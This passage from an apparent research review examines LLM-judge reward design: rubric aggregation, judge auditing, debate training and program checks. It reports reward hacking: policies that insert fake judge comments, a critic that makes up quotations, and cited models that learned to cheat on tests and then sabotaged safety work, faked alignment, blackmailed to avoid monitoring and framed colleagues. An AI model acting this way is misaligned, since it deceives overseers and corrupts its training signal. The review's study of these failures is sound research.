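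Motwani and colleagues reduce the mixing by introducing criteria gradually. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of answers in a group of eight on each active criterion, which comes to 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are in use.

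On short fiction, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the untrained model in 73.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2. A policy trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores, following Gunjal and colleagues' method, won 57.5%. Human annotators preferred the new policy's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing answers in pairs, since pairwise judging without the gradual schedule reached 69.6%, while the schedule with absolute scores reached 55.7%.

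The schedule mattered more on HealthBench. With absolute scores, it improved the result by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6% and above the fixed rubric's 8.3%. The researchers suggest that absolute scores work well enough here because health criteria are easier to verify. None of these experiments isolates the dilution in the theorem, because the schedule also keeps changing what the policy has to optimise.

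*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) assigns credit to individual steps within an answer. Its judge links each verdict to the reasoning step it concerns, and every token in that step receives the resulting signal. If an answer opened with a friendly greeting and then gave a drug warning, ordinary GRPO would reward both equally, but this method can reward the step that contains the warning.

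### Adding up the verdicts

Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence on the total score. Some judges give each criterion a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. Suppose the gain is 20 for plain language and 5 for each of two other criteria, and every unmet criterion scores zero. An answer that meets only the plain-language criterion gets 20 points, while one that meets only the other two gets 10. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

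Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the correct labels to rescale. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise on criteria where the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They split all the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster, find the median of each, and clip any score outside the range between the two medians. This raised the share ranked in the right order to 77.2%. Switching to a stronger judge helped far more, raising it to 84.9% without clipping. Clipping did help substantially in training, though. The policy scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, and 52.2 after training on the clipped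 scores. The ranking tests took the "right order" from GPT-4o's labels in the dataset that Xie and colleagues built, so those percentages measure agreement with a larger judge.

Even with yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum can give different answers the same reward, as it did with A and B. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them up. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a similar method to image captioning, proves that adding the rewards before normalising discards information about trade-offs between them. Two more answers in the warfarin group help show the effect. C only sends the patient to a pharmacist, and D meets all three criteria.

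| Answer | Bleeding (1.0) | Doctor or pharmacist (0.7) | Plain language (0.3) | Reward | Usual advantage | Criteria normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.84 | −0.78 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.45 | +1.48 |

Normalising the criteria first separates A from B, but it ranks B higher even though B leaves out the bleeding risk. Three of the four answers mention a doctor or pharmacist, so A receives a heavy penalty for being the only one that doesn't. The influence of a criterion now depends on how many answers in the group meet it, which the developer didn't choose.

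Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design. They give each criterion a difficulty and a "discrimination", meaning how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the quality level that best explains an answer's verdicts on all the criteria, so two answers with equal totals can receive different rewards.

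Compared with a weighted sum, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points for one policy and changed it by −0.2 and +0.1 points for two others. Each result comes from a single training run. The method assumes that one underlying quality makes an answer more likely to meet every criterion. That is doubtful for the warfarin rubric, because a more thorough medical answer could easily be harder to read. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that several quality scores might suit rubrics with such trade-offs.

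They also found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. Under a weighted sum, those criteria can't affect which answers training favours. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight from criteria the policy already tends to meet to those with more room for improvement. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) compares a flat sum with fixed gating rules and a probabilistic graph, using the same verdicts for all three.

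It isn't clear how much the choice of formula matters. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. An ablation by Gunjal and colleagues is consistent with this. Removing the importance labels from their rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

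The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are the main evidence that aggregation matters, since changing only the aggregation made a large difference to them. The two papers' results may differ because *From Structure to Validity* tested how well rubrics evaluate answers, without training a policy on the scores. A formula that gives too much credit for easy criteria may do little harm on answers that weren't written to exploit it, but hundreds of training steps push a policy towards those criteria.

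## The case against relying on any fixed judge

Even with better criteria and better formulas, the judge stays the same while the policy keeps changing. In the post introducing their August 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues, writing as Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, hypothesise that strong optimization against "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent" will find and exploit flaws in the reward unless developers add something to the process to prevent it.

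The argument against relying on a fixed judge is that convincing it is often easier than doing the task. If persuasive wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, the policy can keep gaining reward long after its maths has stopped improving.

The hypothesis covers judges that are programs as well as those that are language models, since a set of tests is also a fixed source of reward. It doesn't require developers to retrain or replace the judge. In its experiments, the team never changes the judge but adds an opponent that argues against the policy's answers.

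As stated, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because nobody has said how strong "strong" is. If a policy fails to exploit a judge, a supporter can always reply that the training was too short. A flaw also does no harm if the policy never discovers it. In one run described in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge had a planted flaw, but only 5 of the policy's 76,800 outputs were of the kind that could trigger it, and the policy never learned to exploit it. The team's supporting evidence is that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried, though those setups all used maths problems and versions of one judge model.

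### From rewarded cheating to wider misbehaviour

The team worries more about what a model could learn from cheating than about the lost accuracy. A coding agent, for example, might discover that it can edit the tests that grade its work. If training rewards this often enough, the agent could learn the broader lesson that any method is acceptable if it gets the result. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

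The paper cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the study found that after learning to cheat on vulnerable coding tasks, models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training.

Jose and Stastny then reproduced the effect in a different model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest code would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time after 24 steps of GRPO. It also behaved worse in situations that had nothing to do with coding, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and another where it could frame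 a human colleague for breaking the rules. This misbehaviour rose as cheating became more frequent, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The result depended on what the training prompt said about cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the same idea in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. These models described cheating favourably, but after learning to cheat they scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than cheating models that had never seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

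OpenAI found a similar spread when it used reinforcement learning to make its o3-mini model give incorrect answers in a narrow domain. This setup is closer to training against a judge that accepts wrong answers, although a real judge would reward many correct ones too. But some open-weight models have learned to cheat on coding tasks with little or no change in their behaviour elsewhere.

Some of the conditions for exploiting a judge also occur in ordinary training. OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their tasks were graded. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 break-in by its agents found that training had sometimes rewarded unintended methods, which can reinforce such behaviour.

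None of this work measures how learning to fool a language-model judge affects a model's wider behaviour. Jose and Stastny's rewards came from tests, and Kenton and colleagues leave the connection between debate and problems such as deception to future work. A link between fooling a judge and wider misbehaviour is plausible enough to worry about, but its strength seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how the training presents the cheating.

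### The debate experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, using a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. When asked to solve the validation problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Developers would face the same situation if they used each generation of models to train the next.

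The judge voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the true answer, and the share of votes in favour became the reward. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Baseline:** the policy writes a solution, and the judge reads it and votes.
- **Debate:** the policy writes a solution, the same model in a second role writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both before voting. The solver earns the share of votes for the solution, and the critic earns the rest.
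- **Verifiable reward:** the true answers replace the judge's votes. This gives a rough ceiling for what the other two could achieve.

In the debate arrangement, training updates the model in both roles, solver and critic. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the judge and the opponent. The critic exists only to improve the reward during training, and a developer would discard it afterwards and keep the solver.

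To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers and uses all four possible outcomes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

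A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, 0 means that the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong. Suppose a policy answers 100 problems and gets 60 right, both early and late in training, but becomes more persuasive in between:

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.58 |
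| Late | 58 | 2 | 34 | 6 | 0.21 |

The judge accepts 60 answers early on and 92 later, so the reward rises by about half even though the maths hasn't improved. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls from 0.58 to 0.21. The MCC would also fall if a critic pressured the judge into rejecting correct answers, so it is suitable for both sides of a debate.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC, which is slightly too broad. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes may become subtler, and a judge could miss more of them even if training never favoured misleading answers. A reward that rises while accuracy falls is a stronger sign of exploitation.

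### What the baseline policy learned

In the baseline, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. The judge's MCC declined steadily.

The researchers read samples of the output and found that the policy had started inserting comments that posed as the judge's or an opponent's. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. These habits coincided with high rewards for wrong answers.

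The judge's reviews also became shorter and more superficial. Their length fell steadily from about 3,000 words per solution at the start to about 500, and the researchers saw the judge repeat the policy's steps and accept claims that the policy hadn't justified. Since the judge's weights were frozen, the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. Even a developer who had checked the judge carefully before training would have seen long, thorough reviews, and might have had no reason to expect them to get worse.

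Kenton and colleagues warn that even a fairly small number of prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could disproportionately affect the policy's behaviour on other prompts, because a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem.

### What debate changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing. The peak was also higher. The best validation accuracy was 0.7263 for the baseline, 0.7474 for debate and 0.7730 for the verifiable reward. The share of the gap that debate closed is therefore

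$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

The headline figure of 45% thus corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. It is also sensitive to the ceiling, which is the peak of a single training run with the verifiable reward. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that peak had been one point higher, and 57% if it had been one point lower. The comparison between debate and the baseline uses four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident because their method treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

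They consider the stability more important than the extra two points, and this seems right. A developer who had the true answers could stop training the baseline at its peak and lose very little. But essays and research plans have no true answers, and the reward, the only number the developer can see, keeps rising after the quality has started to fall, so the developer wouldn't know when to stop.

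Some of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the debate solver had therefore been optimized less toward the judge's score than the baseline had. But the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40%, and accuracy still held up after that.

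The experiment with a weakened judge also supports debate. The researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reviews to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The baseline policy exploited this judge faster than the standard one. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and a single critique. With the standard judge, the reply made no difference.

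### The critic also exploits the judge

A critic that earns reward by winning votes has the same incentive to mislead the judge as the solver does. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising those that went over. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

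The 150-word cap may be too short to explain a subtle error in a long proof. The cap also did not make the critic honest. Some of its critiques identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, the critic often made confident but unsupported claims, and even made up quotations from the solution.

Instructions did little to prevent this. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and said that its first duty was to the truth. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned reward only for votes against the solution. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, this time in their favour. The solver's accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak.

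Kenton and colleagues don't necessarily consider a dishonest critic a failure. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they care only about the quality of the solver's first answer. This works as long as true criticisms persuade the judge more readily than false ones. In maths they often do, because the judge can check a specific step. The researchers acknowledge that on subjective questions it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound.

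A critic trained to persuade the judge of the truth, with rewards based on the correct answers, improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy, so it could spot errors. The difficulty was in persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because its verdicts were hard to change.

Evidence from outside this experiment is mixed. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues describe, debate training on an easier set of maths problems raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without any training. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human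 judges became more accurate after reading the debates, but results for weaker language models varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In those debates one side always had to defend a false claim, whereas Kenton and colleagues' solver could choose its own answer and had an incentive to choose correctly. Kenton and colleagues also found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training. The results from Carro and colleagues therefore don't contradict theirs, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that hearing both sides will make any language-model judge more reliable.

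### Changes that didn't help

Asking a judge to choose the better of two solutions doesn't by itself protect it from exploitation. A correct solution might expose the faults in a wrong one, but when Kenton and colleagues gave the preferred solution a reward of 1 and the other 0, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. Comparisons efficiently trained the policy towards the judge's preferences, which depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and it doesn't rule out the gains that Motwani and colleagues got from pairwise judging of short fiction, where human readers also preferred the results.

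Asking the solver to write its work in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline, even though it should have made checking easier. Early versions of debate with a frozen critic also did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver, which fits their hypothesis because a frozen critic is also a fixed target.

### Program checks that overrule the judge

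Another way to avoid depending on a judge alone is to let a program make the final decision on anything it can check. Wahi (2026) argues for this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after several months of running systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions, and the software keeps the versions that score best.

This search found weaknesses in the judge without any hint of where they were. In one case, the rewritten instructions told a model to fill its explanations with the terms the judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the model's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding defects.

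Wahi's solution is a fixed order of authority. A program first checks each proposed change for problems such as too many edits, a broken output format, or instructions to read files that the model shouldn't see. If the change fails, the rejection is final, even if a language-model judge would have approved it. A change that passes goes to the judge, and if the judge approves it, the system applies it and reruns the tests. The software then reverses any change that lowers the pass rate.

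Some test sets also contain a trap, a case whose official answer no honest analysis could produce. A model that scores perfectly on such a set has probably found the answer key. Wahi discovered the value of such cases by accident, when models with access to stored results scored 100% on a set that included an impossible case. Without that access, the score was 68.1%.

Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six of these changes passed the program's first checks and won the judge's approval but then made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge's approval was therefore a poor guide to whether a change would work. The other cases are less impressive. Two changes were rejected because the model proposing them was following a higher limit on examples than the program's. Wahi also counts an early rewrite that deleted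 the entire marking rubric, although according to the paper, the automatic system promoted that version and only a human audit caught the deletion.

That incident is a warning that programs, though they can't be flattered, can be wrong in ways nobody thought to look for. With no rubric, the judge returned text that the software couldn't parse, so the software filled in a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 happened to be closer to the human marks than the judge's real scores were.

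Wahi's evidence comes from rewriting prompts, not from reinforcement learning. The models' weights never changed, and a typical run had about five rounds, compared with hundreds of training steps in the experiments that trained policies. Most test sets had fewer than twenty cases. A policy under much heavier optimization pressure might find gaps in the checks that a handful of rewrites would miss.

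Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, does test program checks in reinforcement learning, though without a language-model judge. A small Qwen model learned to carry out tasks such as finishing computing jobs within an authorised allowance. In some tasks, breaking the rules earned more than any permitted strategy. Even when these made up only a quarter of the training mix, the policy ended up breaking the rules for profit in 97.9% of its attempts at one task. Shen then had a program inspect the record of each attempt and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for any violation. If $V_s$ is the highest reward available by breaking the rules and $V_c$ the highest available within them, following the rules pays better when

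$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

If cheating can score 0.9 and honest work 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 makes honest work score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed along the way, the policy trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the policy trained on the task reward alone.

The penalty only partly reversed violations that a policy had already learned. GRPO may partly explain this, because it cancels any deduction applied equally to every attempt in a group. Such a penalty should therefore work best if developers add it before the policy cheats on every attempt.

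Neither study tests training a policy on a language-model judge's scores when a program can override them. Such a setup would be easy to build for the answers about warfarin. A program could check for a dose of ibuprofen above the safe maximum and set the reward to zero, whatever score the judge gave.

Many of a judge's errors have no such check. Wahi lists three kinds of failure as unsolved, including misjudging severity and rejecting sound reasoning because it differs from the reference explanation. In one example of misjudged severity, a judge failed a contract review that had correctly identified an unlawful three-year term because the review hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon. No program can tell in general whether a medical answer understates a serious risk, or whether a short story's ending works. On those questions the reward still depends on the judge, and a critic can help only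 as far as the judge can recognise a good objection.

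## Whether a single score can be explained and audited

When no program can override the judge's score, a developer has to check the judge itself. Suppose the judge gives an answer about warfarin 5 out of 10. The developer might want to know whether it would give that answer a 5 again, what in the answer led to the 5, and whether the written reasons are the real ones. Each question needs its own test, because a judge that always adds a point for a friendly greeting can score consistently and still may never mention greetings in its reasons.

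### What a log of scores can show

An auditor who has only the outputs and their scores can still see how the scores are spread, whether they rose during training, and which features of the outputs tend to accompany high scores. If the same text appears twice with different scores, the auditor can also see some of the noise in the scoring.

A log of answers and scores can't show which features the judge responds to when those features always occur together. Suppose every long answer in the log warns about bleeding and scores 8, while every short answer omits the warning and scores 5. A judge that rewards the warning would produce this log, and so would a judge that rewards length. No statistical method can tell from this log which judge produced it. Real logs are less extreme, but the problem remains wherever good features and superficial ones tend to occur together. It matters a great deal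 if training then produces a kind of answer that the log lacks, such as a long one with no warning, because the judge that rewards length would score it highly and the other would not.

Someone who can run the judge again can separate the effect of the warning from the effect of length by writing a short answer with the warning and a long answer without it, then having the judge score both. Most of the methods below need this access. A developer normally has it, but an outside auditor who receives only records may not. Records that keep only the advantages from GRPO contain even less information, since they lose the level and spread of the original scores.

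### Repeating the same judgment

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured repeatability in June 2026 by asking the same question many times. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict:

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

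If answer A wins 40 of the 50 trials, B wins 8 and 2 are ties, the flip rate is 1 − 40/50, or 20%.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. One task reached 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. Flip rates understate how often two runs disagree. If a task has a 20% flip rate and only two competing verdicts, two independent runs will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

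These tasks were a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. A judge should flip less often when one answer is clearly better, but answers of similar quality are normal within a GRPO group.

Language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. Setting it to zero, which turns off this deliberate randomness, reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although one task still flipped half the time. Yagubyan suspects the remaining flips come from small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests.

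The judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times, using a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a single score a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. GRPO can turn even tiny random differences into full-sized advantages. Averaging eight scores for each answer would shrink the margin to about ±0.4 but require eight times as many judge calls. When a judge gives its score without writing reasons first, using the expected score over its digit probabilities removes the randomness of sampling a digit, with almost no extra computation.

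Noise is probably the least worrying fault in a judge, since random errors tend to cancel out. A consistent preference for something irrelevant is worse, and asking the judge the same question repeatedly will never reveal it.

### Renumbering the scale

One way to find a consistent fault is to change something that shouldn't matter. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (November 2026) reversed the usual 1-to-5 marking scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade, but left the descriptions and criteria alone. A judge that follows the descriptions should now give a 1 wherever it used to give a 5. To compare the two sets of marks, the researchers converted each reversed mark $s$ back to $6 - s$.

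Some disagreement would occur anyway, so they also ran the normal scale twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of outputs that got the same mark both times on the normal scale, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that got the same mark on the normal and reversed scales. A positive $\Delta$ means that renumbering changed more marks than a plain repeat did.

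Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five collections of outputs. In 34 of the 35 combinations $\Delta$ was positive, and in 30 it was above 0.02, their margin for ordinary noise. Repeat agreement ranged from 0.643 to 0.977.

The comparison between two of the judges on a collection of 1,600 summaries shows why repeatability isn't enough:

| Judge | Same mark on a repeat | Same mark after reversal | Difference |
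|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |

A developer who chose the more repeatable judge would pick Gemma, even though the numbering affected its marks about four times as much as the other judge's. On another collection, with a ten-point scale, Gemma's agreement fell from 95.6% on a repeat to 62.3% when the numbering was reversed.

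This fault does no direct damage, since nobody would reverse the scale halfway through a training run, but it shows that the score depends partly on the judge's associations with the numbers and not only on their descriptions. Confusion over the unusual scale doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because GPT-4o-mini was almost as consistent on the reversed scale. On a subset of the summaries, it agreed with itself 90.2% of the time on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but only 65.0% of the time between the two.

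The effect also varied by criterion. Six of the seven judges were most sensitive on coherence or relevance and least sensitive on consistency, meaning whether the summary's claims match the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is more robust when it can check a criterion against a text, although they note exceptions. If they are right, a bare overall score for a short story is among the kinds of score most likely to be affected.

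A partial remedy is to score each output on both scales and average the results. This raised agreement with human ratings of individual outputs in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount, and doubled the cost.

### Changing the prompt or the model

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026). They tested ten reasoning models with different prompts and scales, and concluded that judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate".

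In one task, the judges each rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences. A typical judge's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other task, the judges decided whether each of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions was right, with the correct answers in front of them. Their verdicts were correct 96.5% of the time, and reasoning less beforehand did not change their accuracy.

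The choice of model made the most difference, but changing only the scale could also move a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Toxicity ratings ran high on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because a zero in the middle reads as "neutral" instead of as a midpoint. In Yagubyan's smaller test, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The aggregate deviation can be small because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that rates one sentence a point too high and the next a point too low has an aggregate deviation of zero, but GRPO would reward the wrong one. The average error on individual sentences is a better guide for training. It was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment, and for toxicity it exceeded half a point in 83% of the designs.

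Judges with the same accuracy can also differ in how many wrong answers they accept. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1. If two judges each make 21 errors on the 600 answers, both are 96.5% accurate, but a judge with 80% leniency accepts about 17 wrong answers and one with 24% leniency accepts about 5. A policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that a judge accepts, so developers have reason to measure a judge's false positives before training.

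The tasks were also much easier to judge than most work that needs a judge. The sentences were short, and the exam answers came with a key. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as correct, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would go uncounted. Because the judges had the key, they probably shared few such errors. But the result is weak evidence of how well they would score a research plan or a page of medical advice without a key.

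### How far the criteria explain the verdict

Stability tests show that something irrelevant affects the score, but not what mainly determines it. One way to investigate this is to have the judge score each criterion as well as give an overall verdict, then measure how well the criterion scores predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this measure schematic adherence.

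They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. A judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and gave a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that task and gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted all six verdicts to scores from 1 to 5 and fitted a linear regression:

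$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall score in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that the regression gives that criterion. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is whatever the criteria fail to explain. A second version adds the squares and products of the criterion scores, so that style, for example, can count for more when the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two versions' values of

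$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted overall score and $\bar{o}$ is the average.

Suppose the overall scores of four answers, on a ten-point scale, are 2, 1, 9 and 8, and the regression predicts 1, 3, 7 and 9. The errors are 1, −2, 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 10. The scores differ from their average of 5 by −3, −4, 4 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 50. $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 10/50, or 0.8, so the criteria explain 80% of the variance in the overall scores.

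The results varied enormously between judges:

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.394 to 0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.095 to 0.126 |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) cites the 2025 study for the rounded range of 0.10 to 0.74. It attributes the unexplained share to factors outside the rubric and calls their effect implicit bias, but the regression doesn't support such a strong reading.

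One reason is that the prompt told the judge to choose weights for each task, and a single regression over all 500 requests can't capture weights that vary. Suppose a judge based each verdict on only one of the five criteria and picked each criterion equally often. If the five scores were unrelated and equally variable, $R^2$ would be only 0.2, even though a criterion score fully determined every verdict.

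This defence works only if the criterion scores differ from one another, and they may not. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the scores for individual answers were that closely related, the same imaginary judge would have an $R^2$ of about 0.94, because almost any choice of weights would give the same verdict. Changing weights therefore probably can't explain a value near 0.1 by themselves, unless the criteria are much less correlated within individual comparisons than in the reported figures.

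Formatting failures explain some of the rest. In the two settings where DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning and scored lowest, the software couldn't extract 13% to 17% of its criterion scores and recorded "no preference" instead. The share was below 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation in the verdicts would also lower $R^2$. A low value can therefore come from shifting weights, missing scores, noise or a hidden preference, and the regression alone can't show how much each contributes.

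A low value shows that the criterion scores don't explain the verdicts, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts are bad. A judge that penalized an overdose not covered by any criterion would have a good reason to depart from its criterion scores, although in this experiment the judges' instructions were to use only the five criteria. Whatever the cause of the low value, a developer who showed a doctor the criterion scores as the reason for a verdict would be misleading the doctor.

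A high $R^2$ is weak evidence of good judging. The judge writes all six verdicts in one reply, so a general liking for an answer could raise every criterion score and the overall score together. Even a judge that scored answers only on length could get an $R^2$ close to 1. Such a halo effect would produce the high correlations between criteria, although good answers may also tend to be good in several respects.

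The regression can still reveal that a criterion barely affects the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues found this for conciseness, even though the judges scored it fairly distinctly from the other criteria. A developer who wanted short answers would want to know this before training.

Averaging can hide all of these problems. The benchmark combines its verdicts into an Elo-style rating for each model. When Feuer and colleagues applied the linear regression to these ratings, $R^2$ rose to 0.998. The ranking of models looked almost perfectly explained, even though about half or more of the variation in individual verdicts remained unexplained for most of the judges.

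### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

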